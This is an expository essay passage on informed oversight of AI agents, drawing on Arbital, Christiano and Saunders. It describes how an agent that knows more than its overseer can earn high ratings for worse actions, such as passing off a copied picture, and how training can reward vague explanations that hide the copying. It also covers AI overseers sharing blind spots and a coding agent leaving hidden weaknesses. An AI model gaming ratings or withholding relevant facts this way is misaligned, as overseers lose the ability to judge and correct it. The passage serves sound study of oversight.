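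Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. Suppose an overseer wants an agent to maximize a measure *U*, and rewards each action *y* with an estimate *B*(*y*) of its true value *U*(*y*). If the agent has no better way of estimating *U*(*y*) than the overseer's rating, then trying to earn a high rating is the same as trying to do a good job. If the agent knows something that the overseer doesn't, the action it expects to be rated highest may not be the one it expects to be best. This can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because intelligence alone isn't enough to know, for example, where a picture came from.

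Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for an informative explanation as well as for the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two rewards can conflict. Suppose, as an invented example, that a copied picture earns 9 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer knows it is a copy. A full explanation earns 4 points and a vague one earns 1. The agent then gets 10 points for the copy if its explanation is vague and 6 if a full explanation reveals the copying, so training discourages the explanation the overseer most needs.

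This argument supports a weaker version of the second premise, which says that an overseer can recognise errors only by understanding the agent's strategy. In the weaker version, the overseer needs to know the facts the agent has that bear on whether its action is good. The overseer can reject the copied picture just by knowing that it is a copy, without knowing how the AI chooses what to copy or being able to predict its next picture.

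The person who uses the agent could also rely on AI assistants for some of this knowledge. Christiano hoped that people and their assistants would together know everything relevant that the agent knew. Someone would then have to establish that the assistants were trustworthy, and Xu and colleagues warn that an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the AI it oversees. A second copy of the agent's model would therefore be a poor choice.

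Organisations can also divide the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct an AI's outputs as they appear, developers who look for problems across many cases and can retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct a report on one patient while a developer investigated why the AI's accuracy was falling. The developer has the most reason to study the AI's strategy because they can change it.

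How much of the agent's knowledge an overseer needs depends on the task. An overseer can judge a route through a maze from the route alone, whatever else the agent knows. When a coding agent rewrites a login page, an engineer can easily test that the right password works. Testing that there is no other way in is much harder, and the engineer needs a security reviewer who can find any weakness the agent could have known about.
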